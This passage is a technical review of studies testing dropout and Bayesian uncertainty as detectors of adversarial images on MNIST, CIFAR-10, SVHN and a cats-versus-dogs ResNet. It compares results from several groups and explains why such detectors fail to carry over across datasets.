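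Rawat and colleagues used only one attack, the fast gradient sign method, which they adapted to random networks by computing the gradient from the average prediction of 100 passes. They measured predictive entropy, mutual information and the variation ratio, which is the share of passes that do not choose the most common class. All three rose as the attack became stronger, and they also rose on adversarial images generated using a separate convolutional network.

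As a control, the researchers added random Gaussian noise to the digits. Accuracy fell more slowly than under attack, but uncertainty rose in a very similar way. They took this as a sign that the networks treat adversarial images as lying far from the training data. The similarity is a problem for a detector, though, because it will mistakenly reject a noisy digit that produces the same uncertainty as an attack.

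The perturbations were also large. The direct comparison was between adversarial images with a perturbation budget of 0.5 and images with noise of standard deviation 0.5. That budget is enough to turn any digit into a uniform grey square, and Li and Gal's largest steps were the same size. Rising uncertainty at that strength is weak evidence that uncertainty would also rise under subtle attacks.

Uncertainty was less reliable on images without a digit. The dropout network gave confident predictions on one type of random noise, with pixels drawn jointly from a normal distribution fitted to MNIST. Rawat and colleagues suggested that the network's convolutional structure might be the reason. They did not build a detector. They noted that most of their networks would not scale to large colour images. Dropout was the exception, and they recommended studying it in detail under more advanced attacks.

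### Five attacks on LeNet

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues ran the most detailed of the 2017 tests in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. They trained a LeNet with a dropout rate of 0.5 after the last pooling layer and after the fully connected layer. The network classified 98.7% of clean test digits correctly. They measured uncertainty as the softmax variance over 50 dropout passes.

They attacked only digits that the network had classified correctly, because an attacker has no reason to alter an image that is already misclassified. For each attack, they also made noisy copies of the digits, with random changes about as large as the attack's. One version of the basic iterative method stopped as soon as the label changed, and the other ran for a fixed number of steps, well past that point. They used the $L_0$ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack.

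| Attack | Average $L_2$ change | More uncertain than the original digit | More uncertain than the noisy copy | AUROC of uncertainty combined with density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 6.22 | 92.2% | 79.5% | 0.906 |
| Basic iterative, stopped when the label changed | 2.62 | 99.2% | 99.5% | 0.972 |
| Basic iterative, run well past that point | 5.37 | 60.7% | 35.6% | 0.821 |
| Jacobian-based saliency map | 5.00 | 98.7% | 97.5% | 0.981 |
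| Carlini-Wagner | 4.71 | 98.5% | 96.6% | 0.979 |

Uncertainty rose on 92.2% to 99.2% of the adversarial digits for four of the attacks, but on only 60.7% when the iterative attack ran well past the decision boundary, where the label changes. These percentages include digits whose uncertainty rose only slightly and may still be lower than that of many clean digits, so they are not detection rates.

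The most informative comparison is between the two versions of the iterative attack. The longer attack changed the digits about twice as much, yet it raised uncertainty far less often, and most of its images were less uncertain than their noisy copies. The dropout passes probably disagree most near the decision boundary, where switching off a few units is enough to change the label. This explains the results better than the idea that uncertainty simply measures distance from natural digits, in which case the larger change should have raised it more. The detector would therefore work best when an attack stops near the boundary, since continuing can make the wrong label stable across the passes.

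To cover such cases, Feinman and colleagues added a second score, kernel density, which measures how close an image's last-layer features are to those of training images of the predicted class. For 90.5% of the digits from the longer attack, this score was lower than for the original digit. Most of these digits were therefore still unusual for their new class, although their dropout uncertainty often did not show this.

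The best-known result is an AUROC of 92.59%, from a logistic regression that combined uncertainty with density. It covers all the attacks together, with clean and noisy digits counted as non-adversarial. In the ROC plots, the combination does better than either score alone, but Feinman and colleagues gave AUROC figures only for the combination, so this result doesn't measure how well dropout uncertainty works by itself. They also trained the regression on adversarial digits from the same attacks they used in the test, so an unfamiliar attack might have been harder to detect. They ran the same procedure on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, with more mixed results.

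### Maps of confident nonsense

An attack tests a network only on the images the attack produces. To get a broader view, Smith and Gal used a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Theirs reduced each MNIST digit to two numbers, which placed it as a point on a map where digits of the same class formed clusters. They then took points from all over the map, decoded each one into an image, ran it through the dropout network, and shaded the map by the network's uncertainty.

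Between neighbouring clusters, the decoded images are ambiguous but look like digits. Predictive entropy was high there and mutual information low, as the theory predicts. A related test used midpoints between pairs of test digits from different classes. Averaging the pixels of two digits superimposes them, giving an image unlike anything in the training data, while averaging their positions on the map produces a plausible intermediate shape. Of the two measures, only mutual information distinguished the two kinds of midpoint.

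The map was less encouraging far from the training digits, where it had "holes" of low mutual information. In some of these holes, the decoded images were meaningless, but the network still classified them confidently. Smith and Gal show a typical example, a shapeless figure that the network labelled a 2.

Gal and Smith used the maps to build an attack that needs no gradients. The attacker lays a grid over the map, computes the network's uncertainty at each point, and decodes the low-uncertainty points farthest from any training digit. In their test, 76% of the resulting images received a class probability above 0.9, compared with 60% for nonsense images made with the fast gradient method. The sample was only 15 images, so the difference means little, but the test confirms that such images are easy to find.

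A two-dimensional map covers a tiny part of a 784-dimensional space and contains only images that the decoder can produce. These do not usually include typical adversarial digits, which are clean digits with a faint pattern added. The holes show that dropout uncertainty can fail far from the data, but not how often it fails close to a clean digit, where most attacks operate.

### Dropout compared with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

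The holes could come from dropout or from Bayesian networks in general. To find out which, Gal and Smith compared dropout with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method that researchers treat as the reference for Bayesian inference. HMC draws sets of weights from the posterior itself, and with enough samples its results approach the exact answer. It requires too much computation for networks with more than a few hundred thousand weights, so the comparison is possible with a small network on MNIST but not with a ResNet.

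To get images whose probability was known, they first trained an autoencoder on MNIST, kept the map positions of the digits 0, 1 and 4, and placed a small bell curve on each position. The sum of the curves gave an exact density for the map. They drew 5,000 points from it and decoded them into a training set called Manifold MNIST. When they attacked an ordinary LeNet on this data, the density of the images fell as they became adversarial, so adversarial images did lie off the manifold on this artificial dataset. They also tested a network with HMC, a near-exact inference method, and found that its uncertainty, measured by mutual information, was high where the density was low.

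Gal and Smith then returned to the real MNIST and mapped the mutual information from both dropout and HMC. The two maps agreed in many places, but dropout's mutual information was close to zero at some points where HMC's was not. The HMC map had no comparable holes, which suggests that dropout's holes come from its approximation of the posterior.

Pooling the passes of several dropout networks closed some of the holes and brought the scores closer to those of HMC. An ensemble of ordinary networks without dropout had more holes than the dropout ensemble. The dropout ensemble was also somewhat harder to fool, though this improvement was much smaller than the improvement in the uncertainty map. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, the momentum iterative method changed the label of 37% of digits on a single dropout network and 26% on an ensemble of four. At 0.175, the rates were 91% and 79%.

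HMC seemed to do far better. In the near-ideal setting, with a budget of 0.2, the same attack changed the label of 97% of images on an ordinary network and 32% on the HMC network. Random noise of the same magnitude changed 23% of labels on the HMC network, so the attack was only a little more effective than noise. The average entropy of the attacked images was 0.59 for HMC and 0.03 for the ordinary network, so almost all of the ordinary network's mistakes were confident.

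### Stronger attacks on the same digits

Later work contradicts this account of HMC. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) trained four-layer convolutional networks on MNIST with HMC, with dropout and in the ordinary way, then attacked them with 40 steps of projected gradient descent and a budget of 0.3. Accuracy fell from above 99% to 0.57% for HMC, 0.52% for dropout and 1.10% for the ordinary network. Feng and colleagues also found no significant advantage for Bayesian networks at smaller budgets, so the larger budget does not fully explain the difference from Gal and Smith's result.

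The two attacks also handled randomness differently. Gal and Smith drew a new network from the posterior for each gradient, whereas Feng and colleagues attacked the average prediction of ten draws, which is what the Bayesian model outputs. Feng and colleagues did not rerun Gal and Smith's experiment, so the cause is uncertain. They did re-examine another report of HMC networks withstanding attack on MNIST, in which Carbone, Bortolussi and colleagues gave an accuracy of 97% under projected gradient descent. Errors in the attack code had set many gradients to zero, so the attack had no direction in which to change the image. With the errors corrected, accuracy was 2.2%.

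Feng and colleagues also tested detection on equal numbers of clean and adversarial digits. They rejected the most uncertain images first and measured the network's accuracy on the rest, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If the network classifies every clean digit correctly and every adversarial one wrongly, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, random rejection scores 50%, and a detector that rejects all the clean digits first scores 12.5%.

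| Method | Fast gradient sign | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% |
| HMC | 86.7% | 63.2% |

Dropout detected the one-step attack almost perfectly but did much worse than chance against projected gradient descent, because the adversarial digits tended to have lower uncertainty than the clean ones. HMC could still detect this attack to some extent, so better inference appears to help. The detection score was predictive entropy, and Feng and colleagues found no evidence that epistemic uncertainty worked better.

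The network, digits and budget were the same in both columns, so the dropout detector collapsed only because the attack changed, even though the new attack was oblivious to the detector. Feinman and colleagues had already seen a hint of this in 2017 with a longer iterative attack. Part of the detector's apparent failure to scale from digits to photographs may therefore be a weakness that was already present on digits, but that one-step attacks and attacks stopping at the decision boundary did not expose.

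MNIST has other properties that make a detector look better than it is. Few clean digits have high uncertainty, so a threshold is easy to place. The black borders can also make an attack easy to spot for reasons unrelated to Bayesian uncertainty. A detector's failure on MNIST is therefore a serious concern.

The dataset remains common in research on Bayesian robustness. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) propose defences that model uncertainty about the attacker's strategy. They test image classification only on MNIST, but they use strong attacks. With an $L_2$ budget of 2, projected gradient descent cut the accuracy of an undefended Bayesian network from 96% to 6%, while a network trained on a mixture of randomised attacks was still 70% accurate. Their other experiments are on predicting wine quality and the energy efficiency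 of buildings. They also use FashionMNIST, whose pictures of clothing are as small as the digits, but only as unfamiliar inputs for the digit classifier to reject.

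## The same detectors on MNIST and CIFAR-10

In 2017 and early 2018, four groups each tested detectors or uncertainty measures on both MNIST and small colour images. These paired tests are the most direct evidence on whether results from digits carry over. Some detectors that worked on MNIST failed on CIFAR-10, while dropout uncertainty sometimes worked better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

### One procedure on three datasets

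Feinman and colleagues repeated their MNIST procedure on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of small colour photographs of house numbers. SVHN has the same ten digit classes as MNIST and the same number of values per image as CIFAR-10, 3,072. On all three datasets, they applied dropout at a rate of 0.5, only after the last pooling layer and after the fully connected layers that follow. The networks and attack strengths differed between datasets. The attack budgets below are on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 and come from the group's published code, *detecting adversarial samples*.

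| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | LeNet | LeNet with one more fully connected layer | 12-layer convolutional network |
| Accuracy on clean images | 98.7% | 92.2% | 82.6% |
| Budget, fast gradient and iterative attacks | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Average $L_2$ change when the iterative attack first changes the label | 2.62 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Average $L_2$ change when it runs to the end | 5.37 | 6.56 | 2.14 |

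The AUROC of the combined detector, which uses both dropout uncertainty and kernel density, was:

| Attack | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.906 | 0.890 | 0.722 |
| Basic iterative, stopped when the label changed | 0.972 | 0.821 | 0.811 |
| Basic iterative, run well past that point | 0.821 | 0.999 | 0.954 |
| Jacobian-based saliency map | 0.981 | 0.913 | 0.915 |
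| Carlini-Wagner | 0.979 | 0.928 | 0.922 |
| All attacks together | 0.926 | 0.902 | 0.855 |

Across all attacks, the AUROC fell from 0.926 on MNIST to 0.855 on CIFAR-10, so the share of wrongly ranked pairs roughly doubled, from 7% to 14%.

Four of the five attacks were harder to detect on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, the one-step attack most of all. The long iterative attack was easier to detect, which partly offsets the other results in the overall figure. Without it, the simple average over the other four attacks falls from 0.960 on MNIST to 0.842 on CIFAR-10, a much larger drop than in the overall figure.

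Kernel density explains much of the exception. On CIFAR-10, 98.8% of the images from the long attack had a lower density score than their originals. Dropout uncertainty also changed, but in the opposite direction to what the theory predicts.

### Why uncertainty falls past the decision boundary

When the iterative attack stopped as soon as the label changed, 83.4% of the CIFAR-10 images had higher dropout uncertainty than their originals, but only 4.0% did when the attack ran to the end. For nearly all the rest, the dropout passes agreed more closely on the wrong label than they had on the right one. On MNIST, the two figures were 99.2% and 60.7%.

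An example with two classes shows how this happens. Before a network produces probabilities, it gives each class a score. Let the gap be the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one, and suppose dropout raises the gap by 2 on half the passes and lowers it by 2 on the other half.

1. The clean image has a gap of 4. The passes give the correct class a probability of 0.998 or 0.881, and the softmax variance is 0.003.
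2. The attack reduces the gap to 0, where the label is about to change. The passes now give 0.881 or 0.119, and the variance rises to 0.145.
3. The attack continues until the gap is −8. The passes give about 0.0025 or 0.00005, and the variance is less than 0.000002.

Dropout disturbs the scores by the same amount in all three cases, but this can change the label only near the boundary. The attack keeps widening the gap between the scores and can make it wider than it is for most natural images, so the variance ends up below that of the clean image.

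*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) offers a similar explanation. *Bayesian Hypernetworks* (2017) describes earlier experiments in which model uncertainty rose and then dropped as the perturbation grew.

The reversal was more extreme on CIFAR-10 partly because the attack went much further past the boundary there. In the published code, both versions of the attack come from the same run of 50 steps. One is the image at the step where the label first changes, and the other is the image after the last step. Each step on CIFAR-10 changes a pixel value by at most 0.005, which is an $L_2$ distance of up to 0.28 over the whole image. The label changed at an average distance of 0.48, which is only about two steps, so about 48 steps remained. A step on MNIST also covers at most 0.28, so reaching the average distance of 2.62 at the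 label change took at least nine steps. On CIFAR-10, the total change by the end of the run was 4.5 times as large as at the label change, compared with only twice as large on MNIST.

The dropout variance of the clean images probably matters as well. A network that classifies 98.7% of digits correctly has very low variance on most of them, so a confidently misclassified digit can hardly have less. Variance is higher on a typical clean CIFAR-10 image, so a confidently misclassified image can have much less.

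An attacker could still evade a detector that also rejects images with unusually low uncertainty. If uncertainty rises near the boundary and then falls below its original level, it must pass through the normal range on the way down, and stopping there would satisfy both the upper and lower limits.

### Dropout uncertainty by itself

Ma and colleagues tested dropout uncertainty and kernel density separately on the same three datasets, again with 50 dropout passes. Their test sets had equal numbers of clean, noisy and adversarial images, and a logistic regression trained on the same kind of attack turned each score into a detector. The networks resembled those in the earlier study and classified 99.3% of MNIST, 92.2% of SVHN and 84.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. For dropout uncertainty alone, the AUROC was:

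| Attack | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 0.324 | 0.868 | 0.705 |
| Basic iterative, stopped when the label changed | 0.916 | 0.841 | 0.816 |
| Basic iterative, run well past that point | 0.255 | 0.869 | 0.973 |
| Jacobian-based saliency map | 0.887 | 0.913 | 0.874 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.713 | 0.871 | 0.914 |

The regression scored 0.973 on the long attack on CIFAR-10 by treating unusually low uncertainty as the sign of an attack, which is the opposite of the original idea. A logistic regression with a single score can only rank images by increasing or decreasing uncertainty, and it learns which order to use from its training examples. When Ma and colleagues trained it on fast gradient images instead, it learned the reverse order, and its AUROC on the long attack was 0.027, exactly 1 minus 0.973. The high score is therefore useful only to someone who already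 knows which attack to expect.

The two values below 0.5 on MNIST are stranger, because the regression had trained on the same attacks it was tested on. It evidently learned the less useful order, since reversing its ranking would have given 0.676 and 0.745. A few digits with very high uncertainty may have influenced the fit, whereas AUROC depends only on how the images rank.

Even 0.676 is hard to reconcile with other tests on the same dataset. In their MNIST experiment, Carlini and Wagner found that dropout uncertainty caught 96% of fast gradient and saliency map attacks with a false-positive rate below 1%. Ma and colleagues used default attack settings, a different network and noisy digits among the negatives, any of which could have contributed to the gap. Two laboratories' results for dropout on MNIST can therefore differ by more than most results in the table differ between datasets,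 which is a reason not to read too much into any single pair of numbers.

The Carlini-Wagner row is easier to interpret. Against this attack, dropout uncertainty did better on both colour datasets than on MNIST.

Ma and colleagues ran these tests mainly to compare the detectors with their own score, which measures how quickly the number of neighbouring images grows with distance from an image in the network's feature space. From MNIST to CIFAR-10, the score's AUROC barely changed against the Carlini-Wagner attack (0.992 to 0.989) but fell from 0.969 to 0.824 against the fast gradient attack. The combined detector of Feinman and colleagues also lost the most on the fast gradient attack, so one-step attacks on CIFAR-10 may be hard to detect for reasons that have little to do with dropout.

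### Carlini and Wagner's oblivious attacks

Carlini and Wagner tested ten published detectors, most of them on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was a ResNet. In the tests described here, the attacker ignored the detector and used the $L_2$ version of Carlini and Wagner's attack with no extra confidence.

Most of the detectors performed worse on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Two of them, which add a class or a second network that learns to recognise adversarial images, caught at least 98% of attacks on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, catching 70% meant wrongly rejecting 40% of clean images. Kernel density also caught the attacks on MNIST but failed completely on CIFAR-10, where 80% of adversarial images had a higher density score than their originals and were therefore rated more typical.

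Carlini and Wagner think density works on MNIST because it amounts to a nearest-neighbour classifier on the network's features, and similar classifiers were already known to resist attacks on digits. Their CIFAR-10 result conflicts with those of two other groups. Feinman and colleagues found a *lower* density score on 92.4% of Carlini-Wagner images from CIFAR-10, and in the tests by Ma and colleagues density alone had an AUROC of 0.914 on such images. Both groups used a 12-layer network instead of a ResNet, and Feinman and colleagues used the $L_0$ version of the attack. The CIFAR-10 images alone therefore cannot explain why kernel density failed for Carlini and Wagner.

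Dropout uncertainty, by contrast, detected more of the attacks on CIFAR-10 (95%) than on MNIST (75%), a result that Carlini and Wagner called surprising. The failure to transfer therefore depends on the detector and, for dropout, also on how far the attack goes past the decision boundary.

Carlini and Wagner's experiments on transfer between networks suggest why dropout did well. Each dropout pass in effect uses a slightly different network, so the passes agree on an adversarial image only if it fools many networks at once. To make CIFAR-10 images that also fooled a separately trained network, Carlini and Wagner needed about four times the distortion required to fool one network. On MNIST, the ratio was about 2.5 (5.1 against 2.05). A minimal attack on CIFAR-10 may therefore be more specific to the network it was built for and more likely to fail when dropout removes some units.

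Carlini and Wagner report that their threshold gave a false-positive rate below 1% on MNIST, but they do not report the rate for CIFAR-10. If clean CIFAR-10 images produce higher uncertainty than clean digits, the same threshold would reject more of them, and some of the improvement from 75% to 95% could come from a stricter detector. However, the AUROC figures from Ma and colleagues, which do not depend on a threshold, also rise, from 0.713 to 0.914.

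Carlini and Wagner also do not specify where in the ResNet they applied dropout. If they applied it only just before the output, their result is little evidence about the effect of randomising the deep part of the network. Even so, the detector worked on a ResNet, though the images were only 32 × 32 and the attackers ignored the detector. Carlini and Wagner then defeated it with an adaptive attack.

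### The black border of MNIST

Another detector, proposed by Hendrycks and Gimpel, failed on CIFAR-10 for a reason that Carlini and Wagner traced exactly. It uses principal component analysis, which rewrites each image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns called components. The first components capture the most common kinds of variation among the training images, and the last ones capture the rarest. On MNIST, adversarial digits have far larger weights on the last components than clean digits do, so the two are easy to separate.

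Carlini and Wagner found that these last components contained mostly border pixels. Each MNIST digit sits in the middle of a slightly larger black square, so the pixels around the edge are nearly always zero. The last 74 of the 784 components together account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance in the training images. A typical attack changes pixels all over the image, including the edge, where clean digits almost never have even a tiny positive value.

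CIFAR-10 images fill the whole frame. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the analysis on them, they found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images. The detector had been responding to how MNIST's creators prepared the digits, and an attacker could evade detection on MNIST by leaving the border pixels unchanged.

They demonstrated this for principal components, not dropout, but the black border could also affect a Bayesian network. In a fully connected network, if a pixel is zero in every training image, the data contain no information about the first-layer weights that multiply it. Under exact Bayesian inference with independent priors, these weights would keep their prior distribution, so any non-zero value at the border would make the sampled networks' predictions differ. This would be legitimate epistemic uncertainty, but it would help only on datasets with an empty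 border. The effect should be weaker in a convolutional network, which uses the same filters at the edge as in the middle, and dropout may not capture it because dropout only switches trained weights on and off.

Some researchers continued to test only on MNIST despite Carlini and Wagner's warning. In *Toward Robust Image Classification*, Alshemali, Graham and Kalita (2019) combined dropout uncertainty with a second check for borderline images. This check accepts an image only if at least four of five cropped copies keep its label. They reported an average detection accuracy of 97%, but they used a LeNet and did not test against the Carlini-Wagner attack.

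### Overconfidence and the number of dimensions

The least encouraging result on CIFAR-10 comes from Louizos and Welling (2017), in *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*. They multiplied units by numbers drawn from a flexible distribution that the network learns during training, whereas dropout switches units on or off. They hoped this would match the true posterior more closely. They compared the method with dropout, with two Bayesian networks that give each weight an independent Gaussian distribution, and with an ordinary network. They attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method at increasing strengths and measured predictive entropy over 100 samples.

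On MNIST, the new method behaved much as a Bayesian network should in theory. Its accuracy dropped almost at once to near chance, but its entropy rose almost to the maximum, so it made few confident mistakes. Dropout kept more of its accuracy but was already overconfident, giving its preferred class an average probability above 0.7. *Bayesian Hypernetworks* reports a similar weakness of dropout in its own fast gradient test. As the attack grew stronger, mutual information rose strongly for the paper's proposed method, in which a second network generates the weights, but not for dropout.

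On CIFAR-10, where Louizos and Welling used only five of the ten classes, every method, including their own, was overconfident on the adversarial images. They suggested that the larger number of dimensions might make it harder for a network to be uncertain about such images, and called for further investigation.

Their experiment was not designed to test this explanation. From MNIST to CIFAR-10, the number of classes fell from ten to five, the network became larger, and the dropout network's error rate on clean images rose from 0.5% to 16%. Any of these changes could have affected the entropy. The higher error rate, for instance, means the network had learned the classes less well, so its confidence may have been less reliable even before the attack.

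The result is also compatible with the high detection rates that Carlini and Wagner reported on CIFAR-10. Louizos and Welling looked at average confidence, whereas a detector only needs adversarial images to be more uncertain than clean ones. If most clean images have near-zero entropy, a detector can still catch adversarial images that are overconfident in absolute terms. The attacks also differed. A one-step attack of fixed size can move an image well past the decision boundary, while a minimal attack leaves it just past the boundary.

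### Which differences the experiments separate

At least five things change between MNIST and CIFAR-10: the number of values in each image, the presence of a black border, the network's accuracy, the distortion needed for an attack, and usually the network itself. The studies isolate the effects of some of these changes better than others.

SVHN images have as many values as CIFAR-10 images, so comparing the two datasets partly tests whether dimension is the main obstacle to detection. If it were, the results should be similar. The AUROC of Feinman and colleagues' combined detector differed by about 0.01 or less on three of the five attacks. On the fast gradient attack, however, it was 0.890 on SVHN and 0.722 on CIFAR-10, a gap that dimension cannot explain. The budget was 2.6 times larger on SVHN and the network was more accurate, but it is unclear which of these made the difference.

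Feinman and colleagues also used nearly the same network for MNIST and SVHN, a LeNet with one extra layer for SVHN. With the long iterative attack again excluded, the average AUROC over the other four attacks was 0.960 on MNIST, 0.888 on SVHN and 0.842 on CIFAR-10. More than half of the decline therefore appeared between MNIST and SVHN, where the network barely changed and the classes were still digits, but the images became colour photographs without a uniform black border. The dimension, the border and the accuracy all changed at once in this step.

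The distortion needed for an attack differs more between MNIST and CIFAR-10 than any other factor. To fool an undefended network, Carlini and Wagner needed an average $L_2$ change of 2.05 on MNIST and 0.169 on the CIFAR-10 ResNet. Spread evenly over all the values in an image, this is about 19 of the 255 brightness levels on MNIST and less than one on CIFAR-10. An attack with the same number of steps or the same budget will therefore end up in very different places relative to the decision boundary on the two datasets. The best-controlled comparison in these studies is between the two versions of the iterative attack, because they use the same network and images and differ only in when they stop. On CIFAR-10, changing the stopping point affected the share of images with increased uncertainty more than changing the dataset did at either stopping point.

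No comparable pair of results isolates the effect of network accuracy, because every group that tested detectors on several datasets had less accurate networks on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Feinman and colleagues attacked only correctly classified images, which excludes the network's mistakes but keeps the images it barely gets right. Those images are likely to have high dropout variance even without an attack. A fair test would use one dataset and one type of network, and vary only the training time or the number of training images.

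The combined detector also differs slightly between datasets. Kernel density has a bandwidth, which sets how near a training image must be to count as close. Feinman and colleagues used 1.20 for MNIST and 0.26 for CIFAR-10, while Ma and colleagues used 3.79 and 0.26. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a later review, retested the combined detector and added Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. It also tuned the bandwidth for each dataset and trained the detector on one attack at a time. This tuning gives the density score an advantage that a defender facing an unknown attack would not have. Dropout variance has no bandwidth, but a logistic regression must still learn from known attacks whether high or low values are suspicious.

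The network's effect is the hardest to separate from the data's. Feinman and colleagues and Ma and colleagues used 12-layer networks without skip connections on CIFAR-10, and Carlini and Wagner used a ResNet. Dropout uncertainty worked well against the Carlini-Wagner attack on both kinds of network, while kernel density worked on one and failed on the other. None of these groups ran the ResNet on MNIST or a LeNet on all ten classes of CIFAR-10, so we can't tell from their results how much of any change comes from the images and how much from the network.

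## A ResNet tested on cats and dogs, and the re-examination of that test

The images in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 comparisons were at most 32 pixels wide. In 2018, Smith and Gal tested the dropout detector on high-resolution photographs with a 50-layer ResNet, because Carlini and Wagner had observed that many defences fail to generalise from MNIST. They reported that disagreement between dropout passes still helped identify adversarial images, although the scores were modest. Six years later, Feng and colleagues found errors in the experiment's code. After they corrected these, the detector did no better than chance.

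### How Smith and Gal set up the test

Smith and Gal started with a ResNet already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They replaced its final layer with a dropout layer and a new fully connected layer, then retrained the network to tell cats from dogs in the ASIRRA dataset. The dropout rate was 0.5. The convolutional layers had no dropout, so they produced the same features for a given photograph on all 20 passes.

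They compared three scores using the same trained weights: mutual information with dropout on, predictive entropy with dropout on, and the entropy of a single pass with dropout off. Mutual information is always zero with dropout off, because there is then no disagreement between passes to measure.

Smith and Gal attacked the network with the fast gradient method, the basic iterative method and the momentum iterative method, using $L_\infty$ budgets of 5 and 10 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. They included the momentum method because it had won a recent attack competition and was easier to adapt to a randomized network than the Carlini-Wagner attack. They ran the attacks separately with dropout on and with dropout off. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector.

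The detector was supposed to accept both ordinary test photographs and test photographs with added Gaussian noise. The noisy photographs were a sensible control, since a detector that rejects every slightly disturbed photograph would be of little use, but they later turned out to be one of the experiment's main problems.

The first three columns of figures are AUROCs. The last two show how often the attack changed the label.

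| Attack and budget | Mutual information | Predictive entropy, dropout on | Entropy, dropout off | Labels changed, dropout on | Labels changed, dropout off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative, 5 | 0.728 | 0.071 | 0.322 | 90.0% | 75.7% |
| Momentum, 5 | 0.657 | 0.048 | 0.347 | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Fast gradient, 5 | 0.557 | 0.426 | 0.439 | 56.3% | 51.7% |
| Basic iterative, 10 | 0.708 | 0.069 | 0.302 | 91.7% | 75.3% |
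| Momentum, 10 | 0.661 | 0.053 | 0.350 | 90.7% | 76.3% |
| Fast gradient, 10 | 0.529 | 0.480 | 0.502 | 54.7% | 48.7% |

Mutual information did best against the basic iterative method. Its AUROC of 0.728 is well above chance but much too low for a usable detector. If the scores of adversarial and non-adversarial images followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate would catch only about 7% of the attacks.

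The sample was also small. All twelve success rates are multiples of 1/300, which suggests that each attack was tested on 300 photographs. An AUROC from a sample of that size has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so the fast gradient result at a budget of 10 is hard to distinguish from chance.

Even the slightly better result at a budget of 5 came from attacks that had failed. When Smith and Gal removed the photographs whose label had not changed, the AUROC of mutual information fell from 0.557 to 0.497. The failed attacks alone must therefore have had an AUROC of about 0.63. Removing the failures made little difference for the two iterative attacks.

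One-step attacks were the hardest to detect here, though they had been among the easiest on digits. Smith and Gal suspected that this was connected to the fast gradient method's low success rate, and wrote that it needed further investigation.

### More confident, but less consistent

Predictive entropy had an AUROC of 0.071, compared with 0.728 for mutual information. This means that in about 93% of pairs, the adversarial photograph had lower entropy than the clean or noisy one. By this measure, the network was usually more certain about the attacked photographs.

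Although mutual information is part of predictive entropy, one was higher on adversarial photographs while the other was lower. In an invented example of how this can happen, half the passes on each photograph give the first prediction and half give the second.

| Photograph | Class probabilities on the passes | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| ambiguous but clean | (0.72, 0.28) and (0.68, 0.32) | 0.611 | 0.001 |
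| adversarial | (0.99, 0.01) and (0.80, 0.20) | 0.336 | 0.058 |

The passes on the clean photograph all give similarly uncertain predictions. On the adversarial one, they all assign fairly high probability to the same class, but that probability varies more from pass to pass. Smith and Gal interpreted their results this way, suggesting that many of the ASIRRA photographs were ambiguous to the network, so a detector based on entropy would reject many of them by mistake.

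They concluded that only mutual information had a useful AUROC. Yet predictive entropy would have been the better detector against both iterative attacks if they had rejected the photographs with the *lowest* entropy instead of the highest. At a budget of 5, this reversed detector has an AUROC of 0.929 against the basic iterative method and 0.952 against the momentum method. The attacks had evidently pushed the photographs well past the decision boundary, where uncertainty falls, as it did for the long iterative attack on CIFAR-10. In both cases, an attacker could evade a reversed detector by stopping earlier.

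In Smith and Gal's table, all three attacks changed more labels with dropout on than with dropout off, at both budgets. For the basic iterative method at a budget of 5, the success rate was 90.0% with dropout on and 75.7% with it off. These rates also call into question Smith and Gal's claim that their results showed dropout networks to be harder to attack than ordinary ones.

Doubling the budget also had almost no effect. With dropout off, the basic iterative method changed 75.7% of labels at a budget of 5 and 75.3% at 10. A larger budget should normally make an attack more successful, and Dong and colleagues' version of the same attack had fooled a 152-layer ResNet on 98.6% of images. Something other than the budget was probably limiting the attacks. For example, the steps may have been too small to use the whole budget, or the gradients may have been faulty.

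### The preprint and the published paper

These results come from the preprint. Smith and Gal toned down several claims when they published the paper at the 2018 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. They had described dropout uncertainty as a good proxy for detecting adversarial examples, but in the published version they wrote that earlier researchers had used it for this purpose "with moderate success". They still built on the hypothesis that adversarial images lie off the manifold of natural images, though they no longer said in the same passage that the paper provided evidence for it.

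The published version also adds a warning that attacks implicitly search for images with low uncertainty, even when the attacker knows nothing about a detector, because a confident prediction keeps mutual information low. Detecting an attack through uncertainty is therefore not a separate task from resisting it.

Neither version presents dropout as a solution. In the preprint, Smith and Gal said that dropout alone was not a convincing defence, and acknowledged that successful attacks could remain invisible to the human eye. They attributed this to dropout's crude approximation of the posterior, and called for better approximations that scale to large networks.

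### Dropout on fixed features

ResNets generally use batch normalisation rather than dropout. Batch normalisation rescales each feature using the average and spread of its values. Dropout is easiest to add just before a new final layer. Adding it between the convolutional layers would disturb the features that later layers were trained on, so the whole network would probably need retraining.

Late dropout makes only a tiny part of the network Bayesian. A layer with 2,048 inputs and two outputs has 4,098 weights and biases, while the convolutional layers of a ResNet-50 have more than 20 million. The passes therefore do not measure uncertainty in the features.

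An attack can exploit this by slightly changing a photograph of a cat so that the convolutional layers produce the features of a typical dog. Every dropout pass then starts from those features, and the "dog" predictions are as consistent as they would be for a real dog. No number of passes will reveal the error, because it occurs before the first random step.

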